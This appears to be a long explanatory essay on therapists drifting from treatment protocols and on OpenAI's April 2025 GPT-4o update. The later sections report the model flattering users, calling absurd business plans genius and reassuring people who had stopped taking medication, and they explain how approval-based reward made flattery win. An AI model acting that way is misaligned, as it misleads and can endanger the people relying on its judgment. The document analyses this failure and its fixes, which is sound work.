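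Some of what fades after a workshop may never have been properly learned, and Waller and Turner's definition of drift leaves out clinicians whose training was inadequate. Miller's workshop-only group is a borderline case. Its members did much better with an actor the morning after the workshop than they had before it, but their average was still below the standard. The trial also could not have detected the kind of drift common in treatment for eating disorders, such as when a therapist knows how to weigh her patients but normally doesn't. Clinicians chose which session to send and knew that the researchers would score it for motivational interviewing, so the recordings show what they could do at their best.

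### Coders who drift and clinicians who misjudge themselves

Miller's coders scored a session by listening to the same 20 minutes three times. They first gave overall ratings, then classified every remark by counsellor and client, then timed how long each person spoke. For example, "It sounds as if evenings are the worst" would count as a reflection, and "Did you drink last night?" as a closed question.

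Coders can drift too, slowly becoming more generous as they listen to hundreds of tapes, which would make the counsellors seem to improve. To guard against this, a second person independently scored a random 20% of the tapes, and coders did not know which of theirs would be checked. For most of the study, they also did not know whether a tape came from before training or from a later follow-up, although they could recognise the sessions recorded just after the workshop because these used actors.

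The researchers measured agreement between coders on a sample of 50 tapes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.95 for the ratio of reflections to questions but only 0.65 for the overall MI rating. It was lowest, at 0.51, for the share of reflections that were complex, meaning they put into words something the client had only implied. Double-coding also can't detect when two coders grow more generous together, because they will go on agreeing. Mixing in old tapes with settled scores would reveal that change.

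The researchers learned very little from asking clinicians about their own skill, though asking would be far cheaper. Before training, clinicians who felt proficient in MI scored slightly higher on the overall rating (r = 0.21), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. Those who called themselves good listeners used a smaller share of complex reflections than the rest. Therapists' high opinion of their own CBT skills is a similar problem.

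### Scoring sessions with language models

Few clinics can afford to have people score sessions routinely. According to *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), coders in earlier studies needed 39 to 40 hours of training for one widely used motivational interviewing (MI) scale, and even then agreed only fairly well on some parts. Several research groups have therefore tried using language models to score sessions, and the results depended heavily on what they asked the model to judge.

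Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025) compared GPT-4o with four people, two of them experts in motivational interviewing, and found a group kappa of 0.68 for the chatbot counsellor's remarks and 0.67 for the client's.

Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, had GPT-4.1 and two certified motivational interviewing practitioners code 72 counsellor messages. The model did well on remarks that are easy to recognise from their wording, with a kappa of 0.91 for giving information and 0.66 to 0.69 for open questions. It identified no complex reflections, while the practitioners identified four and three. On a checklist of the programme's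 steps, the model agreed better with one practitioner (0.67) than the two practitioners did with each other (0.53), but it agreed poorly with the other (0.26). The messages came from two practice sessions with a simulated teenager, and newer models may do better on reflections.

The study with the highest agreement also used the most artificial material. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing*, Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.959, where 1 is perfect, between a model's MI scores and the consensus of 16 human raters. But 13 of the raters came from an online panel, and the study relied largely on simulated sessions, in which a language model was told to play a novice, intermediate or expert counsellor. Such deliberate differences are much easier to agree on than those between two ordinary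 counsellors, or between the same counsellor in March and September.

Real sessions have proved harder to score. In *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*, Lilan, Mochama and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 52 recorded group sessions in Kenyan schools. Young lay counsellors delivered a different treatment, and people switched between English, Kiswahili and Sheng. Agreement with supervisors ranged from −0.06 to 0.20 across six aspects of the sessions. The supervisors gave most sessions similar marks, which lowers this kind of figure, and by another measure agreement was substantial on three of the six. The system's marks were also 0.79 points lower on average than the supervisors' on a seven-point scale. Lilan and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the system applied the scoring rules, though supervisors can also be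 too generous.

Even an imperfect scorer could be useful in a programme like this one, where supervisors can review only a fraction of sessions. A scorer that is too strict can still show that a counsellor's scores are falling, provided it stays equally strict. None of these studies followed counsellors over time to see whether it would.

### The client's reaction as a guide

During exposure, a patient's wish to stop is a poor reason for stopping, but in MI the counsellor uses the client's reactions as a guide. She carries on when he starts to give reasons for changing, which MI calls change talk, and tries something else when he argues or defends his habit. If she told the drinker that he must stop, and he replied that his father drank every day and lived to ninety, she would treat the reply as a problem with her own approach, stop pressing him and reflect his view back. Miller and colleagues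 built their workshop around these cues. They told trainees that the workshop would only start them off, and that once they could recognise the cues, their clients would in effect teach them MI.

What clients say in motivational interviewing (MI) sessions is a better signal than whether they enjoyed the session, because studies have found that it predicts whether they later change. Using this signal also discourages the habits that MI is meant to replace, since confronting people tends to make them argue.

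A counsellor can end an argument with a client by dropping the subject. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, describe two opposite mistakes that counsellors make when a client resists, which are pushing too hard and giving up on change to keep the client comfortable. A counsellor who listens only for resistance will hear none after giving up and may think she has done well, so she needs to listen for change talk too.

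Chen and colleagues showed that training a language model not to confront clients can make it less persistent about their goals. They trained three models on pairs of counselling replies in which the rejected reply was always confrontational. All three became less persistent, and only two became more attuned to the client. Instructing a model to be more attuned did not make it less persistent.

Miller's trial only partly supports the idea that clients teach their counsellors. Everyone in the workshop-only group had learned about the cues and was seeing at least five clients a week. But at four months, only the clinicians who received both feedback and coaching had clients who responded better than at the start, with more change talk and less resistance. Miller and colleagues cite an old comparison of clinical practice to learning golf in dense fog, where the player feels the shot but can't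 see where the ball lands. A coach who has the scores from a recording can point out a moment of resistance that the counsellor missed.

### Regular data on how patients are doing

Patients can also fill in a short symptom questionnaire at each session, so that the therapist sees whether they are improving. More advanced systems compare each patient's answers with the usual progress of earlier patients and warn the therapist when someone is doing much worse than expected. A patient who liked an easy session may still report that she binged four times that week, so her answers are less likely than her mood in the room to reward the therapist for avoiding something difficult.

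Therapists need progress feedback because they often fail to predict which patients will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas et al., 2024) describes a study in which therapists made this prediction for their 550 patients. They named three, but 40 got worse. In a later trial, therapists who received no data overestimated their patients' chances at every stage. Those who received warnings and tools for responding to them had become less optimistic by the tenth session, even though their patients did better.

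The benefit to patients is small. The largest meta-analysis in the review, which covers 58 studies, found that symptoms improved by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average patient from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Fewer patients also dropped out of treatment. For patients who were not progressing as expected, the effect was 0.17, rising to between 0.35 and 0.49 when the system also helped the therapist work out what was wrong, for instance with questions about the patient's motivation or the therapeutic relationship.

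In *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, Delgadillo, de Jong and Lucock (2018) tested such warnings in eight English NHS trusts. Patients who were doing badly had better results if their therapist received warnings, but those therapists had also learned how to work through obstacles with a supervisor. Other studies have found no benefit from warnings alone, and de Jong and colleagues note that warnings can demoralise therapists who don't know what to do next. *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (Center for Psychotherapy Research, 2025) reports a review of 47 interview-based studies, which similarly concludes that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists use the data in sessions.

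Many of the trials are weak. Most measured success with the same questionnaire the therapist had been watching, so patients may have learned to pay more attention to those symptoms or to give the answers they thought their therapist wanted. Many were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably, and researchers often had little control over whether therapists used the data. Results have been poorest for people with very severe problems, such as inpatients with personality disorders, and a few studies suggest that feedback may harm them.

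*Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, an analysis of six trials with 131 therapists and 4,549 patients, may have the most relevant finding for drift. If feedback most helps therapists with poorer results, some of them may have drifted from protocol, but they may just as well have been less skilled from the start. Therapists cannot tell from symptom scores whether they have left something out, so one who gets a warning would still have to check the protocol or a recording of the session.

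## Whether departing from protocol harms patients

Supervision and coaching are worth their cost only if patients do worse when therapists leave the protocol. *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders* looked for such harm among 62 men with an alcohol or drug problem whom courts had sent for treatment after a charge of partner violence. The researchers had randomly assigned 29 men to CBT for both violence and addiction, and 33 to drug counselling for addiction alone. Each treatment had a manual and lasted 12 weekly sessions.

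The therapists were experienced addiction counsellors with two days' training in their treatment and weekly supervision, yet they often drifted. They rated their own work on a 28-item questionnaire, and their ratings showed high drift for 25 of the 62 men (40.3%), with little difference between the two treatments. In the CBT group, men who drank or took cocaine during treatment had therapists who drifted more. There was no such link in the drug counselling group, perhaps because CBT depends more on skills that patients practise between sessions. Drift did not predict violence in either group, but the men reported little violence, and because the courts were monitoring them, they had good reason to avoid it or not report it. Drift also did not predict substance use three months after treatment.

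The link with substance use is uncertain because it is based on 17 men and a small number of therapists, so one weak therapist could have produced it. The reported effect sizes are also hard to reconcile. The effect is large for alcohol (0.85 standard deviations) but close to zero for alcohol and cocaine together (−0.08). The significance test implies a difference of at least 1.6, which matches neither figure.

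Nobody independently scored the recordings of these sessions, and therapists may overlook their own omissions. Their drift scores were also close together, with a standard deviation of about half a point on a seven-point scale, so "high" and "low" drift may have differed little in practice. And the drinking may have caused the drift. A man who arrives after a weekend of heavy drinking may need to talk about it, and his therapist may drop the planned exercise to let him. The researchers did not randomise drift and warn that they found only an association, but they still draw a conclusion their data can't support, that adherence "plays a critical role" in reducing substance use.

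### Adherence, competence and results across many studies

Meta-analyses cover far more patients. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, Derubeis and Barber, 2010) combined 36 studies. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 and was limited to studies in which trained raters had scored recordings or transcripts. It also covered integrity, which includes adherence, competence and whether the therapist kept out methods from other treatments. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covers the same relationship in patients aged up to 21.

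The table gives the average correlation of each measure with patients' results. Figures in bold differ reliably from zero.

| | Webb and colleagues | Power and colleagues, simple analyses | Power and colleagues, analyses allowing for shared therapists | Collyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | **0.10** |
| Competence | 0.07 | **0.17** | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Integrity or fidelity | – | **0.15** | **0.23** | 0.06 |

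These correlations are small. Suppose half of all patients recover, and half have therapists who follow the protocol more closely than the rest. A correlation of 0.06 would then mean that 53% of patients with the more adherent therapists recover, compared with 47% of the others. At 0.23, the highest figure in the table, the rates would be 61.5% and 38.5%, a difference most patients would care about. Power and colleagues point out that 0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in results, close to the share usually credited to the therapeutic alliance.

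The two columns for Power and colleagues separate studies that allowed for patients sharing a therapist from studies that did not. Some therapists get better results than others whatever method they use. If those therapists also happen to be good at CBT, a simple analysis will overstate the effect of their CBT skills. In the studies that allowed for this, the correlation for competence was only 0.03, but it was based on seven samples, compared with 32 for the simpler studies, so the drop may have other causes. The integrity correlation of 0.23 comes from three samples, and researchers have not agreed on how to define integrity.

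Therapists' competence seems to matter more in some treatments than in others. For anxiety disorders, Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between competence and results, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in results. For addiction treatment, they found a negative correlation. They ran 18 such comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For social anxiety disorder, Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, found that patients of more competent therapists improved more, as judged by separate assessors.

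Most of this research comes from trials or therapists in training. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, instead studied two ordinary outpatient clinics in Stockholm, where 23 therapists treated 85 patients with depression or anxiety disorders. Patients and therapists each rated how closely the treatment had followed CBT, and experts scored a recording of the fifth session. To measure competence, the researchers had each therapist treat an actor playing a patient with panic disorder, and about three-quarters passed. Patients improved a great deal on average, but neither adherence nor competence predicted who improved most. With fewer than four patients per therapist, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The role-play may also be a poor measure of competence with real patients, since the two earlier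 studies that compared role-plays with real sessions found only a weak relationship between them.

### Why the correlations may be so low

Adherence can correlate with recovery only if it varies. If every therapist in a trial weighed every patient, weighing would show no correlation with recovery, even if nobody could recover without it. Trials come close to this uniformity because researchers train and supervise their therapists to follow the manual. *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, found that every therapist's average was above the minimum for adequate adherence. Collyer and colleagues cite a review suggesting that results level off once therapists deliver about 60 to 80% of a programme. If so, trials mostly compare good adherence with very good adherence, and provide little evidence about therapists who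 never use exposure.

Researchers have good evidence that adherence varies little in trials, but nobody has yet shown that a wider range would reveal a larger effect. The Stockholm study was a chance to test this, but its clinics had promoted standard protocols for years, and 95% of the patients had a recommended one listed in their records.

Measurement is a second weakness, and the evidence for it is more direct. Bergvall and colleagues found no agreement between patients and therapists about how closely the same treatment had followed CBT. A total score can also hide drift. Only four of the 26 items on their questionnaire concern behavioural techniques such as exposure, while nine concern structure, such as setting an agenda. A therapist could leave out all four techniques, get full marks on everything else, and still score 88 out of 104, almost exactly the average that patients gave.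 Collyer and colleagues describe a study of group counselling in which encouraging young people helped with their anxiety, but challenging them made aggression and schoolwork worse. Both were part of the treatment, so a total score would have combined a helpful ingredient with a harmful one. Better methods may still not raise the correlations much, because the correlation for adherence stayed at 0.10 when Collyer and colleagues removed the weakest studies.

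Therapists may also adapt to patients who are harder to treat, which could distort the correlation in either direction. Drift will look more harmful than it is if therapists abandon the protocol when a patient is already doing badly. But if some departures help, they will offset the bad ones and make drift look harmless. There is some evidence that departures can help. *Treatment adherence: the importance of therapist flexibility in relation to therapy outcomes*, a study of psychodynamic therapy, found better results among therapists whose adherence varied more within a single treatment. This variation accounted for about 10% of the differences in outcome. In a study of panic disorder that Collyer and colleagues cite, closer adherence was associated with worse results among patients with little motivation, but made no difference among motivated ones.

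The best results might also come from moderate adherence. A therapist who ignores the manual leaves out things that work, and one who follows it word for word may fail to respond to the patient. If both extremes do badly, a straight-line correlation will be near zero even though adherence matters. Studies of drug counselling and of depression have found this pattern. Jacques Barber worked on both, as well as on the review by Webb and colleagues and the Stockholm study. Bergvall and colleagues looked for the pattern in their own data and did not find it, and Collyer and colleagues had too few studies to test for it.

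It is also possible that following the protocol matters less than its supporters think, which Webb and colleagues offer as one explanation of their results. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis that compared humanistic therapies with others, likewise found that adherence made no difference to which treatment did better. On present evidence, a therapist who departs slightly from a manual probably does little harm. These studies largely haven't tested whether dropping a central task altogether harms patients, because they rarely measure one task at a time and include few therapists who omit one entirely.

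### The dispute over flexibility

*Challenging rigidity in Anorexia (treatment, training and supervision)* (Robertson and Thornton, 2021) suggests that strict use of a treatment manual may itself cause some of the failures that clinicians usually blame on departing from it. People with anorexia often don't want to give up the illness, and they may leave treatment if the manual demands change at once. In one study of CBT for bulimia, close adherence early in treatment was associated with less bingeing but also with more patients dropping out. The paper also describes a team that refuses to treat a 15-year-old who asks for help without her parents, because it regards family therapy as the only proper treatment, even though British guidelines allow individual therapy in such a case.

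Some prescribed steps also seem dispensable. Under the manual for family-based treatment of anorexia, therapists hold a family meal in the second session and ask siblings to attend, but Robertson and Thornton cite research in which neither step necessarily affected the outcome. They add that full recovery rates at the end of this treatment range from 22 to 49%, so therapists have reason to look for improvements.

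Their argument is weaker on the therapeutic relationship. They recommend that therapists spend more time on engagement before pressing for change, and they cite research in which close adherence was associated with worse results when the alliance was poor. But Power and colleagues cite a study in which adherence seemed to help more when the alliance was weak. Robertson and Thornton also describe an analysis of three trials in which the alliance at the first session predicted how closely therapists later followed the manual, but adherence did not predict the later alliance. This does not support the fear that following a manual damages the relationship.

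Defenders of protocols allow therapists some flexibility. The psychologist Philip Kendall calls his approach "flexibility within fidelity". As *Integrating cognitive behavioral therapy into music therapy methods* explains it, the therapist identifies the core components, the parts responsible for change, and keeps them. Everything else can vary to suit the patient, including the structure of a session and the metaphors the therapist uses. *Adaptation, personalization and capacity in mental health treatments* draws a similar idea from British research guidance, which allows researchers to standardise what each part of a treatment is meant to achieve and leave its exact form open. In surgical trials, surgeons can already vary the details and still count as performing the same operation.

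The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Robertson and Thornton want to keep manuals and trials, and to train therapists in core principles taken from them. Their examples of core interventions include weighing the patient, which is one of the tasks CBT therapists most often leave out. They would let therapists stop requiring the sibling to attend, but they don't support a therapist who stops weighing patients because it is unpleasant.

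### Telling adaptation from drift

In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, Wiltsey Stirman, Gutner and colleagues (2015) distinguish changes that leave the core of a treatment intact from changes that weaken it. To apply this distinction, a therapist has to ask what a step is for and whether the altered version still serves that purpose.

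If the man who is afraid of lifts starts with one floor in a glass lift and works up to the full ride, he still makes a prediction and finds out whether it comes true, so the therapist has adapted the exercise. If she teaches him slow breathing on the landing, he may conclude that the breathing kept him safe, and the exercise has lost its purpose. She can weigh the woman with bulimia at the end of the session instead of the beginning without changing anything important. But if the woman stands with her back to the display, she never learns whether three lunches made her gain three kilos. A supervisor with a checklist might tick "weighed patient" in both cases.

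Postponement is harder to judge. An exercise delayed by a week can still work, but a therapist can put it off every week. One safeguard is to decide in advance what would justify a change. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes a method based on if/then rules, in which the therapist switches to a particular tested strategy when a particular event occurs in the session, such as a patient resisting a directive treatment. Under such a rule, a therapist might spend one session using methods from motivational interviewing to address a patient's doubts about being weighed, and set a date to resume weighing. If she writes down the reason and the date, her supervisor can check whether the weighing took place and whether the patient's symptoms improved. Without a record, an anxious therapist can later explain the delay as concern for the patient.

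This test requires knowing which parts of a treatment help patients, and often nobody knows. Collyer and colleagues report the criticism that trials frequently fail to test components separately. As a result, even people who accept the principle disagree about how to apply it. *Integrating cognitive behavioral therapy into music therapy methods* gives replacing homework with musical exercises in the session as an example of acceptable flexibility. Waller would probably call that drift, having argued that most of the benefit of CBT comes from the 167 hours between weekly sessions.

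Research on adherence also needs to distinguish departures that preserve the purpose of a step from those that don't. The drift scores in the study of violent men, like most adherence scores, record only that a therapist departed from the manual. A therapist who replaced a role play with a better one could therefore receive the same score as one who spent the hour chatting.

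## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Clinical researchers often can't tell whether a therapist's departure from the manual was a fault. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is easier to judge because it made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI's standard, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt could only be a stopgap because system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

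By then users had shared many screenshots of the model's praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted a Reddit post about a plan to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT had apparently called the plan genius and advised the user to invest $30,000. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes more worrying cases, in which the model reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication or had harmed animals.

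Some of these users were trying to provoke a silly answer, and people share the worst answers most, so the screenshots can't show how often the model behaved this way. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered a metaphorical reading but said there was no evidence for the literal one.

### Why training came to favour flattery

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

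An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the user signal a weight of *w*, the candid answer totals 0.8 + 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9*w*. The flattering answer wins when *w* is greater than one third. Users' approval can therefore decide the result even when it has much less weight than the main signal, because the two answers differ by 0.6 on the user signal and only 0.2 on the main one.

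Crossing the threshold depends on the ratio of the two weights, so engineers can do it by raising the weight of the user signal, lowering the weight of the main signal, or doing a little of both. In the table, one change gives the user signal a weight of 0.3 and another cuts the weight of the main signal to 0.7.

| Change | Main weight | User weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
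| Neither | 1.0 | 0 | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| User signal added | 1.0 | 0.3 | **0.89** | 0.87 |
| Main signal weakened | 0.7 | 0 | **0.56** | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | **0.69** |

Engineers who tested each change separately would see the candid answer win both times. They might notice that its lead had narrowed in the second row, but only if they were measuring candour. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and the changes to memory and data presumably did not work by altering a weight.

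OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment", in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a general effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, attributes the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, are firmer. They report that the teams who examined the update found that the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

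These accounts agree, but probably all derive from the same internal investigation. A direct test would be to retrain the update without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappeared, but OpenAI's published explanation includes no such result. Experiments with simulated users, in which researchers control the reward, are better evidence that training on approval can cause flattery.

Removing the signal altogether would also have had a cost. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

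### Tests that did not measure sycophancy

OpenAI put the update through all its usual checks before release. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not yet made that work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

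The safety tests missed the problem for a different reason. Those that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. But someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan is neither malicious nor obviously at risk, and the harm comes from an answer they are glad to receive. OpenAI had some tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

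A sycophancy test might not have been enough to stop the update. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that the company should have had one but asks what it would have shown. This is a reasonable question, because someone must also decide how much sycophancy is too much. If the new version had scored slightly worse than the old one on sycophancy but clearly better on science and coding, OpenAI might still have released it.

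### A trial that rewarded the same thing as the training

The A/B test should have been the most realistic check, since real users asked their own questions. OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and included in the test the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

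These results were weak evidence of quality because training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users. OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had added the same kind of ratings as a reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well. Choosing the most popular of several versions increases this bias, since it favours the version that pleases people most, whatever the reason. OpenAI took the test users' approval as proof of quality, much as a therapist in the accommodation loop may take a session that felt good to both people as proof that treatment is working.

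Test users liked the model, but the public mocked it within two days. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and most people may have gone on enjoying the praise. Flattery is also hard to recognise within one conversation, and people in an A/B test react separately and can't compare the answers they get. Someone told that their idea is brilliant may well believe it until they see screenshots of the model telling hundreds of strangers the same thing.

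A longer trial might have helped if people tire of constant praise. OpenAI suggested as much in its first statement, where it said that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. If OpenAI counted how often people return, HH would have passed, because its users were already returning more often. People may come back to an assistant because it helps them or because they have come to depend on its approval.

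### Expert testers whose unease did not count

The problem showed up only in the least formal check, the hands-on testing by experienced staff that OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the results of the offline and A/B tests were good. OpenAI released the update because test users had liked it, and has since called that the wrong decision.

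Accounts differ on how much the testers understood about the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. A member of that team told them the team had found the model too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

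Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding, but they suggest different remedies. If the testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. If they had already identified the problem and managers preferred the numbers, a better test would help only if somebody had the authority to stop a release because of its results.

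### A sudden regression after slower change

The April update was a regression, but it followed other updates, and the trouble had begun earlier. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

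The rollback undid the sudden change but left some of the slower change in place. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, and it probably was. But it dated from late March, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it was one of the versions Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This version was again the default for hundreds of millions of people.

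The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how much flattery contributed, or whether an earlier version would have been safer, since some of the people might have become ill anyway. They do suggest that a model that agrees with everything might do more serious harm than the jokes about cereal cafes implied. OpenAI says it had not given enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

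### What OpenAI promised

In its two statements, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other tests and its A/B trials
- treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good
- give more weight to what expert testers find
- let volunteers try new versions before release, in an "alpha" phase
- measure more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
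- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let users choose between several personalities.

OpenAI has kept some of these promises. By the autumn of 2025, users could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Guo and Wolfe's Model Spec Evals test models against the company's written rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on new default models for ChatGPT, gives separate scores for the May and June updates of the previous default model, so the public can now see some effects of smaller updates. The nearest equivalent to the promised alpha phase is the feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners mentioned in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). That may be a useful check, but partners trying out a model for complex work are unlikely to notice the kind of flattery people meet when asking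 for personal advice.

It is harder to know whether OpenAI now blocks releases over behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. The report's alignment tests mostly concern whether a model respects restrictions and reports its work honestly, which are different problems from flattery. System cards also describe models that OpenAI released, so a version it held back for being too sycophantic would probably never appear in one.

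### Sycophancy in GPT-5

The best public evidence of improvement comes from GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use, and used the score as a reward signal in training. This signal directly discouraged flattery, which addressed the cause OpenAI had identified.

The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, about 64% lower, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers for sycophancy, which it had not done in April. Sycophancy was less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

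The reduction on real conversations is the more convincing result, because a model can learn the quirks of a fixed test. Both results depend on how OpenAI defines and recognises sycophancy. If the scoring mostly catches gushing praise, training against it could leave a model that flatters more subtly, for example by leaving out the main objection to a plan. Experts quoted in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) also saw no easy fix for an assistant that is too eager to please. OpenAI did not publish how common sycophancy had been to begin with, and its comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, so the results don't show how bad the withdrawn update had been.

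There is some outside evidence that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users disliked the change, however. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that users were not connecting with the safer version. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to give users what they liked, even after changing the reward.

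### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's main safety reports on its 2026 default models give no comparable sycophancy score. None appears in the safety section of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the list of tests in the August report on GPT-5.6, or the safety, health and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI may well still run the test internally, but outsiders can't use these reports to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

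The reports do cover emotional reliance, a related problem in which a user comes to depend on the assistant for support. OpenAI added a test for it in October 2025, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. The 2026 versions use a simulated user who tries to draw the model into bad answers over a long conversation, and measure the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. The scores below come from the August 2026 report.

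| Default model in ChatGPT | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 | 0.901 |

Scores for emotional reliance have stayed fairly steady, and OpenAI treats the last two models as comparable. A good score doesn't rule out sycophancy, since a model could discourage dependence on itself and still praise a bad business plan.

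The fall in the self-harm score between June and August was statistically significant. In these deliberately difficult conversations, the share of messages that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This decision is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of OpenAI's May 2025 promise to block a release because of imperfect measures even if its A/B tests looked good. But in August 2026 OpenAI looked for harmful answers, whereas in April 2025 it had relied on whether users liked the answers. The later check was better suited to its purpose, although a trial could still miss an increase in answers that are rare in ordinary use.

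## A verbal habit that grew across GPT-5 versions

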